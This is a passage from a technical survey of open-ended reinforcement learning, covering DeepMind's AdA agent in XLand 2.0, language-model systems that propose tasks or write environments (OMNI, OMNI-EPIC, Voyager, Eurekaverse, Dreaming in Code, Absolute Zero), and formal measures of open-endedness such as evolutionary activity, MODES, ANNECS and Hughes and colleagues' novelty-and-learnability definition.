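XLand 2.0 adds production rules like those in XLand-MiniGrid. These rules turn objects into other objects when some condition is met, and the program can hide all or part of a rule from the player. In one test task, the player has to hold a black cube, but there is none at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube, and another destroys the objects needed to make it.

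AdA learns through meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to learn quickly:

1. Draw a task and a number of trials from one to six. Each trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds.
2. Let the agent play a trial, then reset the world but keep the agent's memory.
3. Repeat until the trials run out, then clear the memory.
4. Update the network's weights to raise the reward collected over the whole series.

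The total includes reward from later trials, so an early experiment that earns nothing can still increase it. After training, the weights stay fixed and only steps 1 to 3 continue. AdA keeps anything it learns about a new task in its memory, which covers about 1,800 time steps. Unlike the first XLand agent, AdA receives the reward as an input.

With the black cube, AdA tried combinations in its first trial or two and sometimes hit the dead end. Once it had found the right pair, it fetched the objects faster on each later trial. By the eighth trial, its score was close to that of a copy trained further on the test tasks.

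### Choosing tasks and copying a teacher

The rules of XLand 2.0 allow at least 10⁴⁰ tasks. Bauer and colleagues generated 25 billion in advance by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. They compared three ways to choose among these tasks: random sampling, an acceptance test like the earlier one with a control policy that does nothing, and a form of prioritised level replay with a store of 1,000 tasks.

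For the replay method, Bauer and colleagues scored each task on the last trial only. In early trials the agent is still exploring, so its value function makes large errors even when the agent is doing the right thing. An error that remains in the last trial is better evidence that the agent still has something to learn. Both selection methods did far better than choosing tasks at random, and replay did best, especially with many trials. Bauer and colleagues note that these errors also tend to grow as the agent gets more reward, which resembles the flaw that Rutherford and colleagues later found in other replay scores.

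AdA also depended on distillation. A network with 265 million parameters in its main part did worse than one with 23 million when both were trained from scratch, but did better when it spent its first four billion steps imitating a small trained network. Imitation helped even when the teacher and student were the same size and the comparison counted the teacher's experience. The researchers suspect that a network picks up bad internal representations early in training, and that training a new network with a good teacher avoids them. This would also help explain why XLand's fifth generation beat the fourth.

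### The comparison with people

The researchers wrote 30 single-player tasks and recruited 100 people to play them. Each person first completed 23 practice tasks to get used to the controls. People would remember a task if they played it again, so each played a given task only once, with one, two, three, five or eight trials. This gave about 19 results for each combination of task and number of trials.

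Both AdA and the people improved with more trials, and on most tasks AdA's score rose at least as steeply as theirs. Unlike AdA, people could use one object as a tool to move another, which almost never happens in XLand. AdA solved a few tasks that people didn't, probably because those tasks needed very precise control.

The study supports the claim about speed of learning better than any claim about overall skill. Players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores, so Bauer and colleagues also divided each group's results by its own best score. This makes the rates of improvement comparable but removes any difference in level. The human players also saw a sharper image than AdA did and had years of experience with physical objects that AdA lacked.

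More trials raised AdA's score on over 80 per cent of 1,000 computer-generated test tasks. A version trained partly on cooperative two-player tasks also improved with more trials on almost 90 per cent of its test set. Two copies of this version together did much better than one copy with a partner that moved at random, even on tasks a single player could solve, so they were sharing the work.

### Larger networks and more tasks

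Bauer and colleagues varied the size of several parts of the system:

- **Network size.** Scores rose steadily as the main part of the network grew from 6 to 265 million parameters. The gain was largest on the tasks where AdA did worst and when it had many trials.
- **Memory.** A longer memory helped even when the whole series of trials already fitted into the shorter one. A simple recurrent network, which has to squeeze its past into one state, couldn't adapt in this environment.
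- **Number of tasks.** Training on 25 billion tasks gave better results than training on 200 million, and the difference was greater for the larger network.
- **Variety of tasks.** When the tasks were too simple, enlarging the network brought less benefit.
- **Number of trials.** Agents trained on up to six trials stopped improving after about 13. With up to 24 trials in training and a longer memory, they kept adapting for more than 30 minutes.

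The last result suggests that a plateau in this kind of agent can come from the training set-up rather than a limit of the method. The trends on size come from one training run per setting, though the researchers saw little variation when they repeated runs. The largest network isn't always the best choice for a given amount of computing.

### What it cost

An XLand agent trained on eight TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, at about 50,000 steps a second. At that speed, a final-generation agent's 200 billion steps take about 46 days, or 370 TPU-days, and training a population of agents multiplies that total. AdA trained on 64 TPUs for five weeks, or about 2,240 TPU-days, including one week for the teacher.

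AdA was still improving when training ended, though more slowly. Bauer and colleagues take this as a sign of the benefits of open-ended learning, but the evidence is weak because any large network is still improving if its training stops early, and the pool of 25 billion tasks was fixed. Repeated rounds of distillation also brought smaller and smaller gains. These points do not settle whether AdA counts as open-ended under a formal definition.

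### What "generally capable" meant

DeepMind described its 2021 agents as "starting to be generally capable within this task space". They could handle new combinations of familiar objects, relations and opponents, and could sometimes cope with a missing ramp. But the claim covers only that task space, in which every task had the same controls, the same physics and a goal built from the same few relations.

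The network received each goal as a table of numbers encoding a formula, although DeepMind's summary also says that players receive a text description of their goal. That wording makes the agent sound more general than it was, because the agent couldn't have followed an instruction that its formulas couldn't express. A reader commenting on *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, an explanation on the forum LessWrong, similarly warned that people who imagine the agent receiving goals in language will overestimate the result.

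### Later work

Much of the follow-up work has been on a smaller scale. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses large pretrained models to write reward rules and trains agents on sets of one to ten XLand-MiniGrid tasks. It describes XLand-MiniGrid as a way to run large experiments on limited hardware. Other researchers have trained agents in worlds generated by video models.

Researchers have also applied learning across attempts to language models. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), a model gets three attempts at each task and can see its earlier ones. Each attempt also gets credit for 60 per cent of the reward earned in the next, so the model has a reason to gather information first. The tasks include Minesweeper and a simulated web shop. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces research on learning to learn up to AdA.

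By 2026, some researchers were using "open-ended" broadly enough to cover AdA. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) applies the term to any reinforcement learning in which the designer knows the set of possible tasks but not which ones the agent will face. Under that definition, an agent trained on a fixed set of tasks qualifies even if it runs out of new things to learn.

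## Using language models to propose tasks and write environments

Many XLand tasks are learnable near-duplicates, so a teacher that looks only for learnable tasks keeps choosing them. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that forever rearranges silverware into slightly new patterns.

Researchers have tried to write formulas for what makes a task interesting, usually based on novelty or surprise. But a search can score well on such a formula without doing anything useful, as novelty search did when its robots wandered out of the open maze. Zhang and colleagues instead ask a language model which tasks are interesting. People write about what they find interesting or dull, and a model trained on this writing learns the distinction. Hughes and colleagues add that, in an evolutionary search, such a model can both produce variations on an example and choose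 which ones to keep.

### Filtering out boring tasks

OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness) first measures learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success rate on a task. It keeps two running averages of the success rate, one that reacts quickly and one that reacts slowly, and progress is roughly the gap between them. If the fast average is 0.40 and the slow one 0.25, the gap is 0.15. The gap also opens when the agent is forgetting a task, so the agent gets to practise it again. Learning progress handles a task that depends on a coin toss better than the learnability score p(1 − p) does, because it falls to about zero while p(1 − p) stays at its maximum forever.

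The program then gives a language model a list of tasks that the agent does well and asks which of the remaining tasks people would find interesting to learn next. It multiplies the sampling weight of each task the model labels boring by 0.001.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a simplified Minecraft, with 15 useful tasks, 90 boring ones, such as collecting five pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. They also used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 written instructions, and AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen for which GPT-4 invented the tasks and wrote the conditions for success. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at least 20 per cent of the time (60 per cent in the kitchen).

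| How the teacher chooses tasks | Crafter, 15 useful tasks | Crafter, all tasks | BabyAI | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 | 4 | 2 |
| Learning progress and language model | 14 | 82 | 8 | 13 |

The full method learned more of the Crafter tasks overall, although it rarely practised the boring ones. It did about as well as a version in which the researchers supplied the correct judgements of which tasks were interesting.

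However, the boring tasks were repeats of useful ones or, in later tests, combinations and rewordings of them. The experiment therefore shows that a language model recognises redundant tasks, but not that it can pick out a stepping stone whose value only becomes clear later, like the crescent that led to the skull on Picbreeder. The kitchen comparison also gives OMNI an advantage, because the other two methods drew random tasks that were mostly too hard. The researchers counted only tasks that came up in training, so a teacher that proposed easy tasks would get a higher count.

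Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to develop faults once a system optimises against it. If someone trained a task generator to score highly on the model, the model might stop being a reliable measure of interestingness. They suggest correcting it with new human judgements.

### Writing the whole environment

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, extend this idea by having the model write the environment as well. EPIC stands for "Environments Programmed in Code". The system works like this:

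1. Pick a task at random from an archive and retrieve the tasks most similar to it, including ones that agents failed to learn.
2. Ask a language model to describe a new task that is interesting and within reach.
3. Have a model turn the description into a Python program for PyBullet, a physics simulator. The program contains the world, the reward, the rule for ending an episode and a separate check for success. If it doesn't compile, the model sees the error and tries again, up to five times.
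4. Ask a model to compare the task with similar ones in the archive, and discard it if it isn't interestingly new.
5. Train an agent by reinforcement learning, starting from the agent that learned the most similar task.
6. Run the success check. If the agent has failed, have the model revise the program, for example by simplifying the world or changing the reward. After a set number of failures, store the task as failed.

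The agent is a small wheeled robot, modelled on R2D2, that can drive, turn and jump. In one run, robots learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, and the system then combined the two. After a robot failed to push a box onto a moving platform, the system left pushing out of later platform tasks.

Faldor and colleagues also ran versions without the archive or without the judgements of which tasks were interesting, and both produced less varied tasks. Because they had limited computing power, their longest run, of 200 iterations, skipped training and assumed that an agent could learn every task. That run shows how varied the proposed tasks were but not whether agents could learn them. In the shorter runs with training, each task had its own specialist agent, as in POET, and the researchers did not test whether any agent could handle other tasks.

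### Voyager: a curriculum without training

In *Voyager*, by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), GPT-4 both sets the tasks and plays the game, Minecraft, without any change to its weights. It is given the player's inventory, surroundings, and past successes and failures, and told to propose a next task that isn't too hard, with the aim of discovering as many diverse things as possible. In response to a second prompt, it writes a JavaScript program to do the task. It then has up to four rounds to fix the program using error messages and reports from the game, such as a note that it needs seven more iron ingots. GPT-4, prompted separately, decides whether the task is complete. If so, the program goes into a library, and later programs can call it.

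In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as other language-model agents. It was the only agent to make a diamond tool, though in only one of three runs. Replacing GPT-4's curriculum with a random one cut the number of items by 93 per cent, and removing the check for task completion cut it by 73 per cent.

GPT-4 had a large advantage in Minecraft because the internet is full of advice on the game. It also controlled the player through ready-made commands and didn't have to see the screen or learn to move. The results show that a language model can order tasks sensibly in a well-documented world, which is easier than doing so in an unfamiliar one.

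Even so, GPT-4 sometimes proposed tasks that required items the game didn't contain, such as a copper sword. The completion check also made mistakes, and in one case didn't count spider string in the inventory as evidence that the player had beaten a spider.

### Eurekaverse: obstacle courses for a robot

*Eurekaverse* (Liang, Wang et al., 2024) uses GPT-4o to write obstacle courses for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. Each course is a Python function that sets the height of the ground at every point and places eight goals along the way. GPT-4o starts from a single example, and a simple test removes courses that are too high or too steep.

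Eight copies of the robot's policy then train in parallel, each on its own set of courses. The program tests all eight on every course so far and usually keeps the best policy. GPT-4o receives the courses that trained this policy, along with figures such as its success rate, and writes variations for the next round. Five rounds took about a day on eight GPUs, and the calls to GPT-4o cost about $15.

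On 20 kinds of test course that GPT-4o had not seen, the final policy reached nearly two more goals on average than a policy trained on courses designed by human experts, and it came close to a policy trained on the test courses themselves. When GPT-4o made the courses harder each round without seeing how the robot was doing, performance rose and then fell. Training only on the first round's courses, or only on the last round's, also did worse.

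Liang and colleagues also report that a robot training on randomly placed ramps and boxes didn't improve at all. This is weak evidence that random courses can't work, because Liang and colleagues give results for only one range of obstacle sizes, and Gilewicz and colleagues found that the range matters a lot.

The gains carried over to a real robot, which jumped gaps of up to 75 centimetres and climbed boxes more than 50 centimetres high. The policy trained on the human-designed courses damaged the robot on a ramp, so the researchers stopped those trials early.

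### Dreaming in Code: building up to a fixed game

While OMNI-EPIC collects separate tasks, *Dreaming in Code* uses generated levels to prepare one agent for a single hard game, Craftax. The system picks a parent level that the agent solves at least half the time but whose existing variations the agent solves less than a quarter of the time. It favours parent levels with a high learnability score. A language model, Qwen3-235B, receives the parent level and the agent's success rates, describes a new level in words and then writes the program. The new level can give the player better starting equipment, weaken the monsters or change the rules for reaching the next floor.

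One fifth of training always takes place in the ordinary game, and the rest in generated levels. Reaching a level's goal earns a bonus worth at least twice the agent's current average return in the ordinary game. Without the bonus, the language model could not distinguish a level that was too hard from one whose goal the agent was ignoring.

After two billion steps, the agent averaged a return of 48.55 on 1,024 new Craftax worlds, compared with 41.59 for the best rival method. It made iron armour in 47 per cent of episodes, against 15 per cent for the best rival, and reached the second floor below ground in 32 per cent, against 9 per cent. It also defeated a gnome warrior in 15 per cent of episodes, while agents from the other methods never defeated one.

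The researchers then removed or weakened one part of the system at a time.

| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Full system | 48.55 |
| Parent levels chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Qwen with 80 billion parameters | 45.88 |
| Qwen with 30 billion parameters | 44.38 |
| Model chooses only the goal and can't change the world | 42.82 |
| Model sees neither the parent level nor the agent's results | 41.12 |

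The result in the last row is about the same as for training on the ordinary game, so writing levels in code does not help by itself. The model needs information about what the agent can already do. It also has to be able to change the world, for example by giving the player tools that the agent can already make, so that practice starts at the difficult part.

All the methods trained for the same number of simulated steps, but the full system took about 32 hours and ordinary training took 9. More than 14 of the extra hours went into recompiling the simulator each time it received new level code. Longer ordinary training might have narrowed the gap, though probably not by much, since earlier agents in Craftax improved little between one billion and ten billion steps.

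### One generated task, from prompt to check

Faldor and colleagues print the full program for one task from their 200-iteration run, so it is possible to compare what the language model described with what it wrote. The prompt asked for a task that was new, interesting and achievable. The model proposed "Construction Site Cleanup", in which the robot has to sort five bricks, five metal scraps and five wooden planks into three labelled bins. It has to avoid a bulldozer and an excavator, and return to its starting point within ten minutes. Here is how the program implements this description:

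| Description | Program |
|---|---|
| Three bins | Three identical solid blocks, one metre square and half a metre tall |
| The robot picks up a piece | The robot touches the piece (1 point) |
| The robot puts the piece in the correct bin | The piece touches the correct block at any time after the robot has touched it (10 points) |
| The robot carries one piece at a time | No rule |
| The excavator swings its arm in a half circle | A ball moves around a full circle |
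| Large reward for finishing | 100 points at every time step while the task counts as finished |

The robot has no arm, so it can't lift a brick into a bin. If the program had followed the description exactly, every agent would have failed, and the system would have stored the task as too hard. The task is possible only because the program's goal differs from the description.

The reward can be wrong. For example, a robot can earn all the points for sorting by pushing each piece against the side of the right block, and a piece still counts as sorted if the robot later knocks it away.

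Faldor and colleagues argue that a separate success check is harder to exploit than the reward, because the agent doesn't train on it. But in this program the check reads the same list of sorted pieces that the reward function fills in, so any mistake in the reward carries over to the check. A robot that pushes all 15 pieces against the blocks and drives home passes the check, even though the bins are empty.

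The same run contains a cluster of near-duplicate tasks about fetching an object and bringing it back. One is outdoors, another is in connected rooms with a five-minute limit, and a third is on two floors with a three-minute limit. Faldor and colleagues regard these as useful variations that could make an agent more robust. That's plausible when the layout changes how the robot has to move, but a different time limit on its own would add little.

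A version that suits this robot would replace the bins with marked squares on the floor. At the end, the check would read each piece's position from the simulator and test whether it lies inside the right square. For a square one metre wide centred at x = 4.5 and y = 0, x must be between 4 and 5, and y between −0.5 and 0.5. The check doesn't use the reward function's records, so errors in those records can't affect it.

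Mistakes can also occur when a model translates code into a description. Zhang and colleagues generated random kitchen tasks as code for their comparison methods and had GPT-4 translate them into words for the agent. In one printed example, the code requires a knife in the pot, but the translation describes a spatula in the pot and a knife in the microwave. An agent that followed the translation would get no reward.

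### How often the steps fail

Few of these papers measure how often such errors occur. The table gives the figures that exist.

| Failure | System | How often |
|---|---|---|
| The program doesn't run | Dreaming in Code | About 40% of programs |
| A model judges the task uninteresting | OMNI-EPIC | 1 of 23 tasks in one run |
| The agent doesn't learn the task | OMNI-EPIC | 6 of the other 22 tasks in that run |
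| The success check disagrees with human raters | OMNI-EPIC | 27.3% |

Programs that don't run are the least serious problem, because the system detects and discards them. Dreaming in Code requests 12 programs whenever it needs ten and fills any remaining places with stored levels. Tasks that agents fail to learn are harder to interpret, since they may be impossible, have a bad reward or need more training.

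Disagreement about whether an agent succeeded matters most, because when the program that checks success wrongly passes an agent, the archive records a skill that the agent doesn't have, and later tasks build on it. Faldor and colleagues had 50 people judge whether agents had completed their tasks, and their verdicts matched the program's 72.7 per cent of the time, though some of the mismatches may be the raters' mistakes. If 27.3 per cent of passes were wrong and the errors were independent, all three passes in a chain would be correct only 38 per cent of the time.

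### Worlds from a neural network

Code can only describe what the simulator supports, a limit that a learned simulator, or world model, does not have. Google DeepMind's Genie models, for example, generate interactive worlds from a text description or a starting image. PetaPixel's *15 Mind-Blowing Interactive Worlds Google’s Genie 3 AI Can Create* (2025) reports that people could act in a Genie 2 world for about 10 to 20 seconds and in a Genie 3 world for several minutes. The abstract of NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3* gives Genie 3's speed as 24 frames a second and describes "promptable world events", which let a user change the world by typing while it runs.

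Google has since opened Genie 3 to some U.S. subscribers through a prototype, which it describes in *Project Genie*. But Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state* notes that DeepMind has always presented Genie 2 as a way to train other AI systems.

The main difficulty with such training is the reward, because another model has to watch the images and decide whether the agent has succeeded. Faldor and colleagues tried this with vision-language models in 2024 and found they were not yet accurate enough, so OMNI-EPIC writes its checks in code. Session length is another limit, since AdA kept adapting for more than 30 minutes in its longest tests, much longer than Genie 3's worlds stay consistent.

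*SIMA 2* (2025) describes a DeepMind agent that practises on tasks proposed by a language model. The agent is a version of Google's Gemini that sees the screen and controls the keyboard and mouse. It first learns mostly by imitating recorded human play in three research environments and seven commercial games. In a new environment, one Gemini model proposes tasks, the agent attempts them, and another Gemini model scores the attempts. The researchers report that the agent learned new skills this way without further human demonstrations. Because all three are Gemini models, the scorer may misinterpret a task in the same way as the agent.

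The researchers measured the agent's performance in unfamiliar games using ASKA, a Viking survival game released in 2024, and 50 Minecraft tasks. They assessed its performance in Genie 3 worlds only qualitatively, so the combination of an agent with a generator of endless worlds is more a demonstration than a measured result.

### Problems for language models to solve

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, and the environment can be as simple as a question and a program that checks the answer. Reasoning Gym, a library that Zafir Stojanovski and colleagues released in 2025, contains more than a hundred programs that generate problems in areas such as algebra, logic and games. Each generator can produce as many problems as a developer wants, at adjustable difficulty, and check the answers exactly. But a generator that writes equations can't produce logic puzzles,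 so it has the same limit as the walker's terrain settings.

Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, has one language model both write problems and solve them. Each problem consists of a short Python program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three hidden. For example, a program might double every number in a list and drop any result above ten, so the input [2, 4, 7] gives the output [4, 8]. The solver may have to predict this output, find an input that produces it or write the program from several examples of inputs and outputs. The Python interpreter checks the answer by running the code, so [2, 4] would also be a correct input.

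This design avoids some of the faults in the construction-site task. The output comes from running the program, so every problem has at least one solution, and the check doesn't depend on a model's evaluation. The system also rejects programs that crash or give different outputs for the same input.

The proposer's reward is zero if the solver never succeeds, and otherwise one minus the solver's success rate. This is close to the score that Rutherford and colleagues tested on solvable levels, but the system has to estimate the success rate from a few attempts. With eight independent attempts at a problem that the solver gets right with probability p, the proposer's expected reward is

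1 − p − (1 − p)⁸.

The proposer's expected reward is 0.29 when the solver's success rate p is 0.05, 0.65 when p is 0.26 and 0.50 when p is 0.5. It peaks near p = 0.26, so the proposer does best with problems that the solver gets right about one time in four. The learnability score is highest for problems that the solver gets right half the time.

Zhao and colleagues report that the model improved on standard coding and mathematics tests without training on any problems written by people. But the reward only measures difficulty, so the proposer receives the same reward for a problem that requires a new idea as for one that requires forty steps of tedious arithmetic, if the solver fails both equally often.

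## Measuring open-ended progress

A walker's success rate on test courses doesn't show whether POET is still generating new courses. The test courses are chosen beforehand, so the score stops rising once the walker masters them. The same is true of more careful scores, such as XLand's percentiles or Rutherford and colleagues' worst-case test.

Scores recorded during training are also hard to interpret. A self-play agent wins about half its games against a slightly older copy of itself, whether or not it is still improving. In hide-and-seek, the hiders' reward fell while they were discovering a new defence.

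Artificial life researchers have worked on this problem since the 1990s. Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024), in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, describe considerable agreement that a continuing supply of useful novelty and continuing growth in complexity are signs of open-ended evolution. There is less agreement on what a system needs to produce them. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025), a study of a simulated world of lifelike moving patterns, still describes the definition as debated and calls for robust metrics.

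### Evolutionary activity

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, start from the idea that useful innovations last. They first choose the components to follow, such as genotypes in a simulation or families of species in the fossil record. Each component has a counter that goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists. They then calculate three statistics:

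- **Diversity** is the number of components present.
- **Mean activity** is the total of the counters divided by the diversity.
- **New activity** adds up only the counters in a narrow band, around the age at which survival starts to suggest usefulness, and divides that sum by the diversity.

Suppose three genotypes have existed for 2, 5 and 9 steps, and the band runs from 4 to 6. Diversity is 3, mean activity is 16/3, or about 5.3, and new activity is 5/3, or about 1.7.

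Some genotypes last by luck. To correct for this, Bedau and colleagues pair each simulation with a "neutral shadow", in which births and deaths happen at the same moments and mutations at the same rate, but the individuals that reproduce or die are chosen at random. They discount any activity that also appears in the shadow.

The method was applied to Echo, John Holland's simulation of agents that fight, trade and mate, and to two fossil data sets, one covering 7,111 families and the other 3,358 families of marine animals.

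| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero | All the shadows, and Echo with extreme mutation rates |
| 2. Bounded activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo with moderate mutation rates and frequent interaction |
| 3. Unbounded activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

The comparison is uneven because the fossil record has no neutral shadow model, so Bedau and colleagues assume that any family successful enough to leave fossils was well adapted. They also acknowledge that recent rocks contain more fossils to study, which could exaggerate the growth in diversity.

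Diversity counts as unbounded here only if its highest value so far, divided by the time elapsed, does not approach zero as time goes to infinity. This means diversity has to grow roughly in proportion to time. Diversity that grew forever with the square root of time would count as bounded.

The test is too easy in other ways. *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* (Maley, 1999) presents a series of toy models, the last of which achieved unbounded activity. The models were so unimpressive that Maley concluded open-ended evolution must involve more than unbounded activity. A single genotype that never changes can also raise the mean indefinitely, because selection preserves it in the real run while it soon disappears from the shadow.

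Bedau and colleagues point out another weakness, which they call the emergence problem. Because the researcher chooses the components in advance, the statistics can't directly detect a new kind of component. For example, if the counters track cell types, the first multicellular animals would show up only through their effect on the variety of cells.

### The MODES measures

Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, in *The MODES Toolbox*, replace the shadow with a simpler filter. They mark every organism at a given moment, wait a fixed number of generations, and keep only the genomes that still have descendants. They then reduce each genome to its informative sites, the positions where a change would affect fitness. Four measures use what remains:

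- **Change** counts the genomes that were not in the previous sample.
- **Novelty** counts the genomes that were not in any earlier sample.
- **Complexity** is the largest number of informative sites in any one genome.
- **Ecology** is the Shannon entropy of the population, which is higher when there are more types and when they are more evenly balanced.

Suppose four successive samples contain the genomes {A}, {A, B}, {B} and {A, C}. In the fourth sample, change is 2, because neither A nor C was in the third, and novelty is 1, because only C is new to the run. A population that cycles between old forms therefore has change above zero but no novelty. The entropy of the fourth sample is 1 bit if A and C are equally common, and 0.47 bits if A makes up 90 per cent of the population.

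A short waiting time lets many genomes pass by luck, because without selection it takes a median of 2N generations for everyone in a well-mixed population of N to descend from a single individual. Selection speeds this up. Dolson and colleagues recommend keeping the ratio of waiting time to population size the same when comparing systems.

They also suggest a better way to decide whether growth is bounded than judging whether a line on a graph looks flat. Researchers can fit several mathematical curves to the data and check whether the best fit has a limit. Other researchers did this for bacteria in a laboratory experiment that had run for more than 60,000 generations, and found that fitness followed a curve with no upper limit.

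Dolson and colleagues tested the measures on Avida and on simple evolving bit strings, and the results agreed with what researchers already knew about both systems. In 2018, Soros used a preliminary version of the measures to test three of the proposed conditions for open-ended evolution in Chromaria. Dolson and colleagues report that removing any one of these conditions gave strong evidence that it was necessary for change and novelty in that world. The measures are most useful for comparisons like this, where the researcher changes only one thing in the system.

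### Counting solved environments

A system that generates its own tasks gives researchers something else to count. Wang and colleagues introduced ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, along with Enhanced POET. An environment must meet two conditions to count:

1. When the system creates it, it is neither too easy nor too hard for the agents produced so far in the run, including retired ones.
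2. Some agent in the system eventually solves it.

In the table's made-up example, a new course passes if the best score of any walker so far is between 50 and 300, and a walker solves it by scoring 230.

| Course | Best score of current walkers | Best score of retired walkers | Eventually solved? | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 80 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 150 | 310 | Yes | No, too easy for a retired walker |
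| C | 20 | 10 | No | No, too hard |
| D | 90 | 60 | No | No, never solved |
| E | 180 | 140 | Yes | Yes |

The count is 2. As course B shows, without the retired walkers, a system could forget a skill, learn it again and receive credit twice.

Wang and colleagues plotted the median count over five runs of each version of POET. The two curves rose at about the same rate at first, then the original's levelled off while Enhanced POET's kept rising. We would expect this from the two kinds of terrain, so it is some evidence that the count works.

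ANNECS can overstate progress when the agents generalise badly. POET's walkers are specialists and often fail on courses other than their own. A rearranged course may therefore be moderately hard for all of them, and solving it adds one to the count even if it requires no new skill. An agent with a general ability to walk would find the same course too easy. A slightly different hill also adds as much to the count as a new kind of obstacle.

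### Novelty for an observer

All these measures depend on someone deciding which differences matter. Sigaud and colleagues make this explicit by defining a process as open-ended for an observer if, at any time, it will later produce something the observer considers new. Such a process must produce infinitely many distinct things, since each new one is always followed by another.

By this definition, a fixed pool of tasks can't be open-ended, even one as large as AdA's 25 billion, although Sigaud and colleagues accept that a finite supply may be enough in practice for an agent with a limited lifespan. Very dull processes do qualify if they never run out of new goals, such as a program that sets itself the goal of counting to 1, then 2, then 3, and so on, or a robot that aims for speeds ever closer to its maximum without reaching it. To exclude such processes, Sigaud and colleagues suggest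 either that the observer demand things that are "substantially new" or that the process be required to generate new kinds of goal as well as new goals.

Hughes and colleagues try to say what "new" means. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which could be images, research papers or successive versions of an agent. An observer studies the artifacts up to time t and then predicts the artifact at a later time T. The loss, ℓ(t, T), measures how wrong the prediction is, and E stands for its expected value. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

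- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. If the observer stops learning, there is always a harder artifact to come.
- **Learnability:** for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Studying more of the history always makes a given artifact easier to predict.

Hughes and colleagues use the example of a television to show why novelty and learnability are both needed. Random static isn't novel, because once the observer has learned the odds of each dot being black or white, every later frame is equally hard to predict. A television that regularly switches to a random new channel with its own pattern may stay novel, but it isn't learnable, because the old channels contain no information about the next one.

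### A slide show that meets both conditions

A small change to the television produces a system that passes. Suppose a slide show tosses a coin at every step. On heads it keeps the current picture, and on tails it replaces it with a random picture that it has never used. An observer who stops watching at picture t does best to guess that picture T will be the same. The guess is right only if every toss in between came up heads, so the chance of being wrong is

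ℓ(t, T) = 1 − 2^−(T−t).

| Observer stops after | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 | Picture 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.938 |
| Picture 2 | | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Picture 3 | | | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Picture 4 | | | | 0.5 |

The loss increases along every row, which satisfies the novelty condition, and decreases down every column, which satisfies learnability. The slide show is therefore open-ended by the formal definition. But an observer who watches every picture always has a loss of 0.5 on the next one, and never learns anything that would help predict a new picture.

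The novelty condition requires the loss to increase, but the increase can be of any size. The loss can't go above 1 here, so the increases have to shrink. For an observer who stops after picture 1, the loss rises only from 0.9990 on picture 11 to 0.9995 on picture 12, so picture 12 adds almost no novelty.

Removing the upper limit doesn't solve the problem. A particle that moves one unit left or right at random at each step still meets both conditions, even though it is only drifting. The best prediction of its position is where it was last seen, and the average squared error of that prediction equals the number of steps since then, so the loss grows without limit.

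This weakens the case that Hughes and colleagues make for POET. They argue that its courses are novel because mutations are unpredictable, and learnable because each mutation is small, so a course's ancestors help predict it. Terrain that mutated at random with no walkers on it would have both properties. Their argument also covers the walkers' skills, where it is more convincing, because a walker has to learn something before the system can use its course to make new ones.

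Hughes and colleagues expect the observer's choice of loss to capture what is interesting. For example, a student reading a research paper tries to predict its method, not its font. But Hughes and colleagues also require the observer to fix the loss before knowing anything about the system, since otherwise an observer could ignore the real artifacts and invent better ones. An observer who has chosen to predict the pictures in a slide show can't change the loss after finding them boring.

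### How long a system stays open-ended

No one can watch a system forever, so Hughes and colleagues also define open-endedness up to a time horizon. They judge AdA to be open-ended for about one month. The artifacts are successive versions of the agent, and the observer is a person trying to predict the agent's future abilities. Hughes and colleagues say that novelty starts to level off after a month because the task space and the agent's network are too limited, and that AdA would almost certainly stop being open-ended if given ten times the computing power.

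That figure is an interpretation of AdA's published training results. Hughes and colleagues did not test how well people could predict AdA's abilities. The training run lasted five weeks, so the estimated horizon covers most of it. A horizon in months also depends on the hardware, since the same training would take less time on faster chips. Simulated steps would be a better unit for comparing systems.

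An observer can run out of capacity while the system is still producing new material. Hughes and colleagues give the example of someone reading ever more advanced Wikipedia articles. Once the reader's memory is full, new articles push out old ones, and a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will find an article on the chain rule harder to follow. Reading more no longer helps, so the learnability condition fails even though there are still new articles to read.

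### Different observers, different answers

Hughes and colleagues use AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned Go by playing itself, to show how much the choice of observer matters. AlphaZero is open-ended only for an expert, who finds each new version surprising and can learn from its games. An average player eventually can't learn from them because the style becomes too strange. An oracle that already knows perfect play and only tracks how often each version beats it never finds anything new.

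They offer two replies to the complaint that this makes open-endedness subjective. First, once researchers fix an observer, anyone can test by experiment whether a system is open-ended. Second, all reasonable observers might eventually agree, if their predictions come to resemble Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every computable explanation and favours the simplest. No computer can carry out that method exactly, so the second reply can't settle a disagreement between two actual observers.

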